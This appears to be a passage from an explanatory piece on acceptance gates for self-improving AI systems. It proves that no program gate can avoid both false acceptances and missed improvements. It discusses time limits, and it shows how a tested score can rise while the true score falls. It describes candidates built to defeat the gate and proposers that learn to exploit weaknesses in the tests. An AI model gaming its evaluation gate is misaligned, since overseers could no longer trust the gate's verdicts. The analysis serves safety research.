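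1. Run the gate on the incumbent and this candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts, the candidate scores 0, no better than the incumbent, so the gate has made a false acceptance. If the gate rejects, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. The candidate always produces an output because the gate always reaches a decision. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own complete code in this way.

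Letting the gate make random decisions doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and errs with probability at most one third on every candidate. An ordinary program could go through all the possible coin flips, calculate the gate's probability of accepting, and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a program.

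Unlike sampling error, this limit doesn't shrink with more data. The proof covers a case with only one input and an exact score, where the gate can read the candidate's whole code and run for any finite amount of time.

The theorem rules out a gate that makes no false acceptances and misses no improvements. Statistical gates such as SGM and Two-Gate limit false acceptances but allow missed improvements, so the theorem doesn't contradict their guarantees.

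A time limit on evaluation removes the problem because it stops a candidate from running the gate inside itself. If the gate runs each proposal for up to T steps, checking one proposal can take more than T steps. A candidate that runs the gate therefore runs out of time and scores 0, so the gate is correct to reject it. Such a gate can correctly accept or reject every proposal, but only according to its score within the time limit.

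The theorem is of little practical concern for ordinary proposers. It proves that every gate has some candidate that defeats it, but not that a language model trying to repair a coding agent is likely to write one. A proposer with no information about the gate can't construct such a candidate deliberately.

Real proposers usually get some information, such as earlier verdicts or a reviewer's comments, and can learn from it to predict what the gate will accept. This is more likely to produce a candidate that exploits weaknesses in the tests than one that contains a copy of the gate.

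### When the tested score rises and the true score falls

The time limit that makes a correct gate possible also lets the tested score differ from the true score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives an example with 2k tasks. A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its tested score is the number it solves within the limit. The starting program eventually solves every task, but none within the limit. After each update, the program solves one more task within the limit but no longer solves another at all.

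After i updates, the program solves i tasks quickly, fails i tasks and solves the remaining 2k − 2i slowly. Its tested score is i and its true score is 2k − i. With 100 tasks and 50 updates, the tested score rises from 0 to 50 while the true score falls from 100 to 50. Every gate decision is correct about the tested score, and the decline does not require any candidate to have information about the gate.

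The theorem on accumulated gains still holds here, but only for the tested score. Deducting for an imperfect reward can't extend the guarantee to the true score, because the two scores start 100 points apart.

The starting program in the example is artificial, but the trade-off is realistic. Many useful edits make an agent finish sooner, such as MiniMax M2.5's edits to create output files earlier. Under a time limit, such an edit can raise the score even if it makes the agent give up on tasks it would have solved with more time. That is a loss only if users would wait longer than the test's time limit. Otherwise, the tested score is the one that matters.

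If they would wait, the developer can occasionally repeat the evaluation with a longer time limit, so that slow successes count again and the loss becomes visible. A proposer that adapts to the schedule of these longer tests might still cause some decline between them, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* leaves open how fast that decline could be.
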